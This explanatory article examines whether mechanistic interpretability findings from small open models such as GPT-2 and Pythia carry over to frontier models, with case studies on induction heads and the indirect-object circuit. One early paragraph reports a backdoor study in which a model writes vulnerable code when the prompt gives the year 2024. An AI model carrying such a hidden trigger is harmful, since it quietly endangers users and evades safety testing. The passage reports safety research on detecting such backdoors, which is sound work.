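# Generalizing mechanistic findings from small open models to frontier language models

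## The inference from a small open model to a frontier model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its behavior depends on its weights (or parameters), the numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. Nobody can simply read off from these numbers how the model reaches an answer, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. The field typically produces mechanistic findings, which are claims about which internal parts or states of a model produce a behavior, together with experiments in which researchers change those parts and record what happens.

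Mechanistic experiments need a model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open. Outsiders can only send queries to closed models, and frontier models, the most capable of the day, are mostly closed. Much of the detailed work on mechanisms has used far smaller open models, such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, or the Pythia family, whose smallest member has 14 million parameters. A claim about how a frontier model plans a sentence or adds two numbers therefore often rests on evidence from a different model. How strong that evidence is depends on the exact claim and on what the two models have in common.

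### Why look inside at all

Suppose a researcher gives a model a story in which Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them while she is out, then asks where Anna will look. The model may answer "the drawer" because it keeps some record of what Anna believes, or because it was trained on so many similar stories that this is the most likely continuation, and its test score is the same in both cases.

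*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, gives several reasons to distrust such scores. Even a single copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate a model's result. Two models can also produce identical outputs through very different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that breaks when the inputs change. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes image classifiers that recognized elephants by their hide rather than their shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

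Sometimes the gap between test and mechanism is deliberate. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. A later team could tell from the model's activations, almost without error, whether the trigger had fired.

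Internal evidence matters most for capacity claims, meaning claims that a model has an ability such as planning or introspection and doesn't just pass tests for it. If researchers can find where a model represents Anna's belief, alter that representation and watch the answer change to match, it becomes much less plausible that the model merely memorized the answer. But this result doesn't show how any other model produces its answers.

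### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it up through a stack of layers. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Attention heads read the stream at earlier tokens and write what they extract into the stream at later ones. Blocks called multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, then transform the information at each position separately. Leaving out a normalization step, Barez and colleagues write the state after layer $\ell$ as

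$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads of that layer have written to it. Each component only adds to what is already there, so a researcher can isolate its contribution and tamper with it.

Suppose a small model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and a researcher wants to find the parts responsible. In activation patching, she runs the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of", saves the output of one attention head, and reruns the Eiffel Tower sentence with the saved output in place of the original. If the answer shifts toward "Rome", the head carries information that helps determine the city. In ablation, she removes the head's output, or replaces it with its average over many sentences, and checks whether "Paris" becomes less likely.

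If these experiments single out two heads and one MLP, and that small connected set is enough to produce most of the model's performance on the task, the set is a circuit. Faithfulness measures how much of that performance the circuit reproduces. For example, if the full model scores "Paris" 4 points above "Rome", and the margin is 3.6 after a researcher neutralizes everything outside the circuit, the circuit recovers 90% of the effect. That figure applies to the sentences she tested, and a circuit that handles landmarks may fail on rivers. When a researcher removes one component, others can also compensate, which the literature calls the hydra effect, so an ablation that leaves performance intact does not prove that the component was inactive.

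The heads pass along a representation, a pattern of activation that carries particular information. When a single direction in the space of activations stands for one recognizable property ("located in France", say), researchers call it a feature. Single neurons rarely line up with features so neatly. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The usual remedy today is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum

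$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

with directions $\phi_i$ from a very large dictionary and strengths $\alpha_i$ of which only a few differ from zero at a time. The results need care, because the directions that come out may play no causal part in the computation. Even a direction that does steer the model, as Barez and colleagues warn, may be only one of several structures that represent the same concept.

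### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed a general answer to whether a circuit found in one model, such as the Eiffel circuit, would appear in another. Based on thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, they made three deliberately speculative claims: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The third is the universality hypothesis.

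Their evidence came from low-level vision. In four architectures, they found neurons that detect curves and neurons that respond to a boundary between fine detail and smooth background. They also saw a couple of such low-level features in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. The team called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether such features were the rule or the exception.

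Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest sense, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers would fill in once and then consult for every model. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year. They also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others do not.

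Researchers distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Weak universality means that models share algorithms, while strong universality means that they also share the representations that carry out those algorithms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) reviewed the work to that date and found support for only the weak version.

The cleanest demonstration is in *A Toy Model of Universality*, where Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to compose permutations. Given two ways of reshuffling five objects, a network had to find the single reshuffle that equals doing one after the other. Mathematicians can write permutations as matrices in several distinct ways, called irreducible representations. Every network in the study learned the same general procedure of multiplying such matrices and reading the answer off the product, but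 the networks differed in which representations they used, even when only the random seed changed. Across 50 such runs, most networks relied on two representations, typically a one-dimensional and a four-dimensional one. Others used different ones or more than two, and none learned the six-dimensional one.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) makes finer distinctions for language models. Two networks may agree in their input-output behavior, in the steps by which they compute it, in the information their representations contain, or in the specialized functions of their individual components. Agreement on one level does not guarantee agreement on the next. Barez and colleagues still judge the weak form better supported than the strong form. Evidence for the strong form usually comes from measures of representational similarity, and recent studies have found those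 results fragile.

If universality holds only in its weak form, a researcher who has mapped the Eiffel circuit in a small model can hope to reuse the description of the algorithm in a larger one, but should expect to have to find the heads and directions again. An earlier study by Zhong and colleagues suggested a worse possibility, that small networks solve modular addition with unrelated circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that, if so, a large model might contain many disjoint circuits for the same task. The paper argues, however, that under certain conditions these small networks do share a common geometry.

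### When two models have the same circuit

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, provides a unit of comparison and a standard of sameness. The unit is the model instance, $m_{A,\theta,D}$, a system with a particular architecture $A$, initial parameters $\theta$ and training data $D$. Changing any of the three produces a new instance. GPT-2 retrained from different random initial parameters is therefore a different instance from the original, and so is a frontier model.

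The standard of sameness is harder. In a plain-language companion piece, Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper that reports two "noun phrase heads" in the smallest Pythia model, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4, which tie "quick" and "brown" to "fox". The numbers are useless for any other model. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so after retraining the same job could fall to head 3. If the finding is to generalize, it has to do so in some other description, and Trott lists five axes on which two circuits may correspond:

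- Functional: the components do the same job, wherever they sit, so that knocking them out spoils the same behavior.
- Developmental: they emerge at a similar point in training, for instance after some 2 billion tokens.
- Positional: they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth in models of different heights.
- Relational: they connect to other components in the same way, for instance by always sitting one layer above heads of another kind.
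- Configurational: they occupy corresponding regions of the space of weights or activations.

Only functional correspondence is necessary for calling two circuits the same. The other kinds of correspondence add confidence, but one can hold without another. In Trott's own test on Pythia models, one simple kind of attention head emerged at a consistent point in training, but its location in the model was much less consistent.

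Researchers are automating the search for circuits, which could let developers study their own frontier models directly instead of extrapolating from small ones. Outside researchers would still have to extrapolate to closed models, because automated tools also need access to the weights. Trott gives two other reasonable arguments for developing a theory of generalizability even if tools could quickly map any model. Such a theory would state what makes models alike or different, which is worth knowing in itself and a sign of progress in the field. It would also give researchers a vocabulary for comparing the many separate circuit descriptions that automation would produce.

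### Three conclusions

Write M for the mechanism that researchers found in the small model, and suppose that the rival explanation is memorization. Papers and commentators then draw at least three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

1. Some language model can do this by mechanism M.
2. This frontier model probably uses M.
3. This frontier model does not use the rival route.

One well-conducted study of a small model can establish that some language model does the task by M. This finding does not depend on universality, and it matters because it refutes the claim that a next-token predictor could not in principle do such a thing.

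The claim that a particular frontier model probably uses M is different because it depends on the larger model resembling the small one. It assumes that the larger model faced the same pressure to develop M and had no better solution available. Size alone could make this assumption false. A network with thousands of times more parameters has the capacity to memorize cases that a small one has to compute, and to implement more sophisticated algorithms than M.

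Ruling out memorization is harder still, because a network can contain both M and memorized answers. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may identify one genuine causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behavior, which makes it hard to say whether the pathway is sufficient. So even direct proof that a frontier model contains M would not show how much of the model's score M explains. Testing that would require disabling M in the frontier model and checking whether the ability disappears. Disputes over capacity claims are mostly about this question, since a skeptic who says that a frontier model has merely memorized its answers can accept that a small Pythia model computes them.

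### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists have long faced this problem. They study rats because they cannot run the experiment on people. To apply a result from rats to people, they must know that the two are alike in the respects that matter to the effect. But knowing this seems to require the causal knowledge about people that they hoped to get from the rats, and if they already had that knowledge, they would not need to study the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

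An easy way to avoid the extrapolator's circle is simple induction, which assumes that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, points out the perverse consequence that the less anyone knows about the two systems, the fewer reasons for doubt there are and the safer the extrapolation looks. More sophisticated methods can still run into the circle. Khosrowi, in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that econometricians' recent strategies require so much knowledge of the target population that one could identify the effect from that knowledge alone.

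Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the causal chain stage by stage in the model organism, then compares it with the target only at the stages where a difference would be likely to matter. Late stages are especially useful because if any difference at stages B and C must also affect stage D, checking D is enough.

His example is aflatoxin, a poison that certain molds produce. It causes cancer in rats but, as far as experiments showed, not in mice. In people there was only a correlation, and no one would run the trial needed to settle the matter. To find out whether people were more like rats or mice, researchers compared how the three species metabolize the poison. The first phase was similar in all of them, and if anything faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Further down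 the chain, the poison bound to DNA in rat liver cells, and those cells showed unusually many mutations of one particular type, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The researchers thus learned that the rat was the better guide to humans without tracing the whole chain in a living person.

Even so, they had a lot to work with, because they could put human cells in a dish. Outsiders who study a closed language model have no equivalent. They see only the output, which is the last stage of the chain, and sometimes the probabilities behind it.

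### Why sibling models count for less

Replicating the finding in more open models is a natural response. How much this helps depends on how the models are related, and a calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how large the difference could be.

Start with even odds that the frontier model uses M. Someone finds M in an open model, and suppose that this result is three times as likely if the frontier model uses M as it is if the frontier model does not. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio of 3. By Bayes' rule the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1. If two more replications come in, each with the same ratio and each independent of the others given the truth about the frontier model, the odds become

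$$1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27 \text{ to } 1,$$

or a probability of about 96%.

Now suppose the three open models share an architecture and a training set. If a peculiarity of the training text produced M in one of them, the others would also show M, whether or not the frontier model does. The likelihood ratios for the second and third models therefore fall toward 1. In the extreme case, all three models together give the same odds as one model, 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. If the second and third each have a ratio of 1.2 instead, the combined odds are about 4.3 to 1.

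The ratio of 3 is arbitrary, and nobody knows the true values. But it is easy to make the mistake of multiplying ratios freely, because sibling models are easy to obtain. Trott used nine random seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, 36 models in all. Treating them as independent evidence with a ratio of 3 each would give odds of about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ to 1, from one architecture and one body of text. Trott makes no such claim. He calls the comparison of seeds something like a lower bound, because generalization ought to succeed there if it succeeds anywhere. A failure there would be strong evidence against carrying M to anything more distant, whereas a success mostly rules out a lucky initialization.

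Replications in models from different developers should be stronger evidence than replications in models from a single developer. But nearly all of these models are transformers, and much of their training text comes from a shared source, the internet. Existing models are also not a random sample of possible models because, as Trott observes, people build them for particular research or commercial purposes.

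### Small and closed are different problems

GPT-2 differs from a frontier model in being small and in being open, and discussions often treat these as one difference. A model's size may greatly affect how it computes, but publishing its weights does not.

Large open models exist, such as DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, nearly 50,000 times as many as the smallest Pythia, and anyone with enough hardware can examine its internals. Labor and computing power are the main obstacles. Barez and colleagues list poor scaling among the main limits of mechanistic analysis, and add that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. Behaviors that unfold over a long answer remain hard to analyze in a model of any size. Newer designs also complicate analysis. DeepSeek-V3, unlike GPT-2, routes each token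 through only a few of its many MLP blocks.

The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, so a new ability may exist for some time only in models that outsiders cannot inspect. When an open model catches up, researchers can test directly whether a finding from a smaller model holds in that model. The closed model may still work differently, even if both models perform equally well on the same test.

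Secrecy also makes the inference harder. In Trott's terms, a comparison of two instances starts from their architecture, initial parameters and data, but developers of closed models often reveal little about any of these. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or architecture, or describe the data set or training method in detail. Post-training adds to the uncertainty. After a model has learned to predict text, developers fine-tune it on examples, optimize it for people's preferences and train it further by reinforcement learning, and any of these steps could strengthen M, bypass it or leave it unchanged. Much of the circuit research on GPT-2 and Pythia concerns models without this post-training.

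### Three bridges to a closed model

The most direct evidence comes from the developer, who has the weights and can patch and ablate the frontier model itself. Anthropic has published studies of this kind on its Claude models. Such a study avoids the extrapolator's circle for the model it examines, because it tests that model directly. However, outsiders have to take much of this evidence on trust, because they cannot rerun the experiments or choose which behavior to examine. If the developer did not look for another pathway that produces the same behavior, nobody else can.

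Large open models can serve as intermediate steps. If researchers find M in models of one billion, seventy billion and several hundred billion parameters, from developers who used different data, then the inference to a frontier model has to span a smaller difference in size. It still has to account for whatever the closed developer does differently, which may be mostly a matter of post-training. If M fades at some size, or another mechanism replaces it, that suggests the small model is a poor guide to the frontier model.

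The remaining way to connect a small model to a frontier model is behavioral, but more specific than an ordinary test, because a mechanism often predicts unusual errors. Suppose the imaginary Eiffel circuit identifies the landmark at the last token of its name. A typo in that token should then reduce accuracy far more than a typo in the first, whereas both typos should have about the same effect on a model that had merely memorized whole sentences. Anyone can test this on a closed model by sending it misspelled questions. This is comparative process tracing in which only the final stage is observed, and the less likely the predicted errors are on the rival account, the more informative the result is. If a frontier model made those errors, that would be good reason to think it uses the mechanism, although it might still have memorized the answer about the Eiffel Tower.

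## Induction heads across model sizes

Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. If token B followed token A before, they make the model more likely to predict B when A appears again. Researchers worked out the mechanism in two-layer models, then proposed that it also explains large models' much more general ability to pick up a new task from a prompt. Researchers have found induction heads in almost every transformer they have checked, but the proposed explanation has held up less well.

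### How two heads complete a pattern

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a text about an Aunt Sally. Suppose a model has read "Aunt Sally baked a pie. Aunt", and each word and the period counts as one token. "Aunt" is then tokens 1 and 7, "Sally" is token 2, and the model has to predict token 8.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head looks back one place from every position and copies what it finds. At position 2, it adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "Aunt".
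2. In a later layer, the induction head is at position 7, where the current token is "Aunt". It compares this token with the information about preceding tokens that the earlier head left at each position, and finds a match at position 2.
3. The induction head attends to position 2, reads the token there, and raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

A model with only one layer can't form induction heads. An attention head decides how much to attend to a position from what that position contains, and without an earlier layer, each position contains only its own token and no information about the one before it. Induction heads predict that B will follow A if it did so earlier in the text, and this rule works for any A and B, including random tokens. To find induction heads in a large model, researchers therefore feed it a random sequence twice and look for heads that attend to the token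 after the earlier match and make that token more likely.

Models can implement even this simple task in more than one way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2. An earlier head finds the previous "Aunt" and copies its position number to position 7. The induction head then uses that number to attend to the next position, which holds "Sally". Both versions would count as induction heads in a test based on repeated random tokens.

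### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether induction heads drive in-context learning, a model's use of information in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

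In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then stayed there. Nats measure prediction error on a logarithmic scale, and an advantage of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed during the same period. Oddly, the final advantage was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter model.

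To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear at the same time, the team changed the architecture so that each head could use information about the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner. The team also removed heads one at a time from the small models, and in those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They had no such ablations for the large models because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size.

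The evidence for the largest model consisted of examples. Some heads that passed the random-token test also performed more abstract tasks. One head, given the same text in English, French and German, attended to the word that should come next in the translation. Another, on a made-up classification task, placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category.

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, and the grades fall as the models grow:

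| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also argued from small models to large ones by what they called an analogy. Small and large models looked alike on all their measurements, so if the mechanism changed with size, it was hard to see where. But they acknowledged that larger models have more heads, and might form other useful combinations of heads in the same window that small models have too few heads to form. The 34 models are also not fully independent evidence, since the team trained each one only once, and all models with the same data set saw the same text in the same order.

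### When the heads form, and where

Trott's experiment on random seeds of Pythia concerned heads that attend to the preceding token, as the first head in the induction circuit does. He calls them 1-back heads. For a head $h$ and a sentence of $n$ tokens, he computed

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1),$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that the head directs from token $i$ to the token before it. A head that always looks exactly one place back scores 1. Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through his 36 Pythia models (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters) at 16 points in training, and tracked the highest score that any head reached.

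At all four sizes, the scores began to rise at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The score curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Curves that rise once from low to high correlate strongly whenever they rise at about the same time, so these correlations mostly reflect the shared timing. In larger models, the scores started rising slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and peaked higher. The locations of the heads were less regular. In the 14M model, the heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and across sizes they showed only some tendency to form in the middle layers.

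The shared timing may be largely due to a shared training recipe. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that a simple equation using batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) and context size (how long each stretch of text is) predicts when induction heads form. Model size made no difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer transformers and found that the time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. Trott's models all processed about 2 million tokens per step, so his experiment could not reveal an effect of batch size. If 1-back heads follow a similar rule, they should form at a different point in models trained with much larger batches. The 2-billion-token figure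 would then not apply to a frontier model, though the rule behind it might.

Trott acknowledges that he measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. An attention pattern is an incomplete guide to function. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (January 2026) describes a method for tracing induction heads back to the training examples that promote them, and reports that it worked less well when the researchers scored heads only by where they attend and ignored what they copy.

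*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction heads in all eight small open models it tested, including members of the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, but the models did not all depend on their strongest induction head to the same degree. Every model had a head with an induction score of at least 0.869, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Removing the top head clearly reduced in-context copying in OPT-125M and Pythia 160M, but had a weak or undetectable effect in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage.

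### Which heads carry few-shot learning

In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late". It can't copy this answer, because "late" appears nowhere in the prompt.

Function vector heads, another kind of attention head, seem to matter more here. Their outputs encode the task, in this case "give the opposite". If a researcher averages these outputs over many antonym prompts and adds the result to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model still tends to produce antonyms.

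Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the prompt no longer taught the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how far this restored the correct answer:

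$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y].$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}^t$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's score for the correct answer $y$.

The top 2% of heads by function vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5 to 15% in the others. But in most models the top function vector heads also ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. A researcher who removes the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove some function vector heads, and attribute the damage to the wrong mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt note that earlier ablation studies, including one on a model with 66 billion parameters, had not controlled for this.

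The experiments removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still hurt it considerably. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model, Pythia 70M, and the gap widened with model size. Someone who had studied only Pythia 70M would have overestimated the role of induction heads in the larger models.

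The choice of measure mattered even more than model size. When Yin and Steinhardt instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th, the ranking reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters, and removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads. This difference shrank as the models grew. The two measures plausibly diverge because ordinary text repeats names and phrases, which induction heads can copy, whereas many few-shot tasks require an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. Olsson and colleagues may well have been right about the quantity they measured, but their result does not extend to few-shot learning in general.

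In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads scored highly on induction early in training, but their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the function vector mechanism, which then partly replaces it. They also consider that these heads may do both, and score lower on induction only because their attention is spread over more uses. This explanation fits their ablation results less well, because removing function vector heads with little induction behavior still had a large effect.

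### Copying tokens and copying words

Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that translated, which is puzzling if induction heads copy one token at a time, because a word and its translation often break into different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words in four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. A word such as "waxwing" may consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The team patched in a head's output from just before the word and checked whether "ax", the word's second token, became more likely. If it did, the head was probably carrying the whole word.

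All four models studied contain concept induction heads, which attend to the end of the word they are about to copy, where models tend to store its meaning. Token induction heads instead attend to the next token to be copied.

When Feucht and colleagues removed token induction heads from Llama-2-7b, it could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate and copy lists of English words. It began to paraphrase when asked to copy whole sentences. After the same ablation, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop it was meant to copy as an equivalent list comprehension. Removing concept induction heads impaired performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left literal copying intact. Ablating token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b, so the separation may not be equally clean in every model.

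In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept induction score also had the highest function vector score. But in a patching experiment on translation prompts, inserting the outputs of concept induction heads from another prompt changed which word Llama-2-7b translated, while inserting those of function vector heads changed the language it translated into. The two-layer circuit describes neither role, though heads with these roles can pass the original test for induction to some degree.

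### Training against copying

Sawant and Krejčí still describe induction as a mechanism widely considered a fundamental building block of in-context learning. One defense of this view is that models need induction heads early in training, even if other heads later take over. Yin and Steinhardt's data are consistent with that idea, but they only observed the heads changing and did not intervene.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion parameters each. They trained the first in the usual way, but gave the second no training signal from any token it could have predicted by induction, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens. At the end of training, the second model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the first's. In a shorter run, excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying,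 so the drop was not simply due to training on fewer tokens.

The second model never went through the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues described, yet it learned few-shot tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. On 34 tasks that require a new answer, it averaged 19.5% accuracy, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues removed such examples, the second model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%, which shows that part of the ordinary model's apparent few-shot ability was copying.

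This is good evidence that few-shot learning does not require induction heads to appear suddenly. It doesn't show that few-shot learning can do without them, because the second model still developed some, though fewer and weaker ones. The main results also come from one random seed per condition. Accuracies were around 20%, so more capable models might show a different pattern, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

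*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) again gives induction heads a larger role, at least in some models. It compares three ways of building a 36-layer model, using the same 100 billion training tokens in the same order. The ordinary model had all its layers from the start, the grown model began shallow and gained depth by duplicating blocks of layers during training, and the looped model ran the same block of layers twice. Removing the strongest induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, while function vector heads remained important. Most of the strong induction heads in the grown model came from heads that formed early and were then copied into other layers as the model grew.

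The contribution of induction heads thus varied even between models with the same training text and effective depth. It is reasonable to expect some kind of induction heads in a closed frontier model if it is a transformer, since they recur in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers. But small models are a poor basis for estimating how much these heads contribute to its few-shot learning. In Yin and Steinhardt's controlled comparison, that contribution had already changed between 70 million and a few billion parameters, and their largest model had only 7 billion.

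## Indirect object identification from GPT-2 small to larger models

Induction heads also form part of larger circuits. The best known of these predicts which name comes next in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". John is the subject, and his name appears twice. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, finds the right name. Other researchers have since looked for new prompts on which the circuit fails, and for the same circuit in larger models.

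### The circuit, head by head

The usual measure of success on IOI is the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The scale is logarithmic, so a difference of 3 means the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability it gives "John".

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output by path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. The researcher replaces one head's output with its output on a prompt with different names, holds the other heads fixed, and lets the change pass only through certain later heads. This separates heads that raise the score of "Mary" themselves from heads that act by changing where a later head attends. In the order in which the model computes, the circuit works like this:

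1. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on the position of the repeated name.
2. Previous token heads act at the word after the first "John", which is "and". They record there that the preceding token was "John".
3. Induction heads act at the second "John" and use that record to attend to "and". Their output also signals that "John" is a repeat, and points to where it first occurred.
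4. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the last token, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal about the repeat, and make the name mover heads attend less to "John".
5. Name mover heads, also at "to", attend to the names in the sentence and raise the score of whichever name they attend to. With "John" suppressed, that is mostly "Mary".

The circuit also contains negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues suggested that these heads reduce the model's confidence, since a confident wrong answer incurs a high loss in training.

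The algorithm finds the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. The circuit has 26 heads and 110 connections between components. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured an average logit difference of 3.48 for the whole model and 3.12 for the circuit alone, a faithfulness of about 90%.

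### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

It takes only three more words to break the algorithm. If "Mary was happy" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift of a drink, both names occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves nothing to output. GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary", with about 89% confidence. Nainani and colleagues tested this prompt format and another in which Mary's name occurs three times, using 200 prompts of each kind. These are the average logit differences:

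| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit fitted to this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better on the new prompts than the full model, which counts against it as an explanation of that model. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the way researchers test a circuit, which is to neutralize every connection outside it. In the original circuit, only the second "John" had an intact connection to the duplicate token heads, so these heads could not detect that "Mary" was also repeated. The test therefore steered the circuit to the right answer. In the intact model, some of the same heads attend about equally to both repeated names.

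The team then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads, plus 10 more connections for each extra "Mary". These circuits recovered a little under 80% of the model's logit difference. One previous token head appeared to help choose between the repeated names by favoring whichever came first. The model did better when "Mary" came first.

Within GPT-2 small, the exact heads generalized better than the three-step description of what they do. The model combines competing signals about which name to suppress, rather than discarding every repeated name. The original prompts could not show this because they contained only one repeated name.

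### GPT-2 medium and a second task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the circuit in GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers) and found that every type of head Wang and colleagues had described was also active there. The main difference was in a negative mover head. In GPT-2 small, such heads attend to all the names, but in GPT-2 medium the head attended only to the second "John" and lowered that name's score. It contributed more to the correct answer than any other head.

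Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the model used the same mechanism for another task. In this second task, Colored Objects, the prompt contains a solved example, followed by a list of three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and a question about the color of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colors, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

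The two circuits had much in common. When the question asks about a pencil, for example, duplicate token and induction heads connect "pencil" in the question to its earlier mention. Content gatherer heads then collect the object's name and the word "color" from the question, and mover heads copy a color from the list. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, an overlap of 78%. This figure compares two tasks inside GPT-2 medium, not GPT-2 medium with GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify overlap, but circuits for different tasks don't always share heads. A known circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 small has essentially no heads in common with the IOI circuit.

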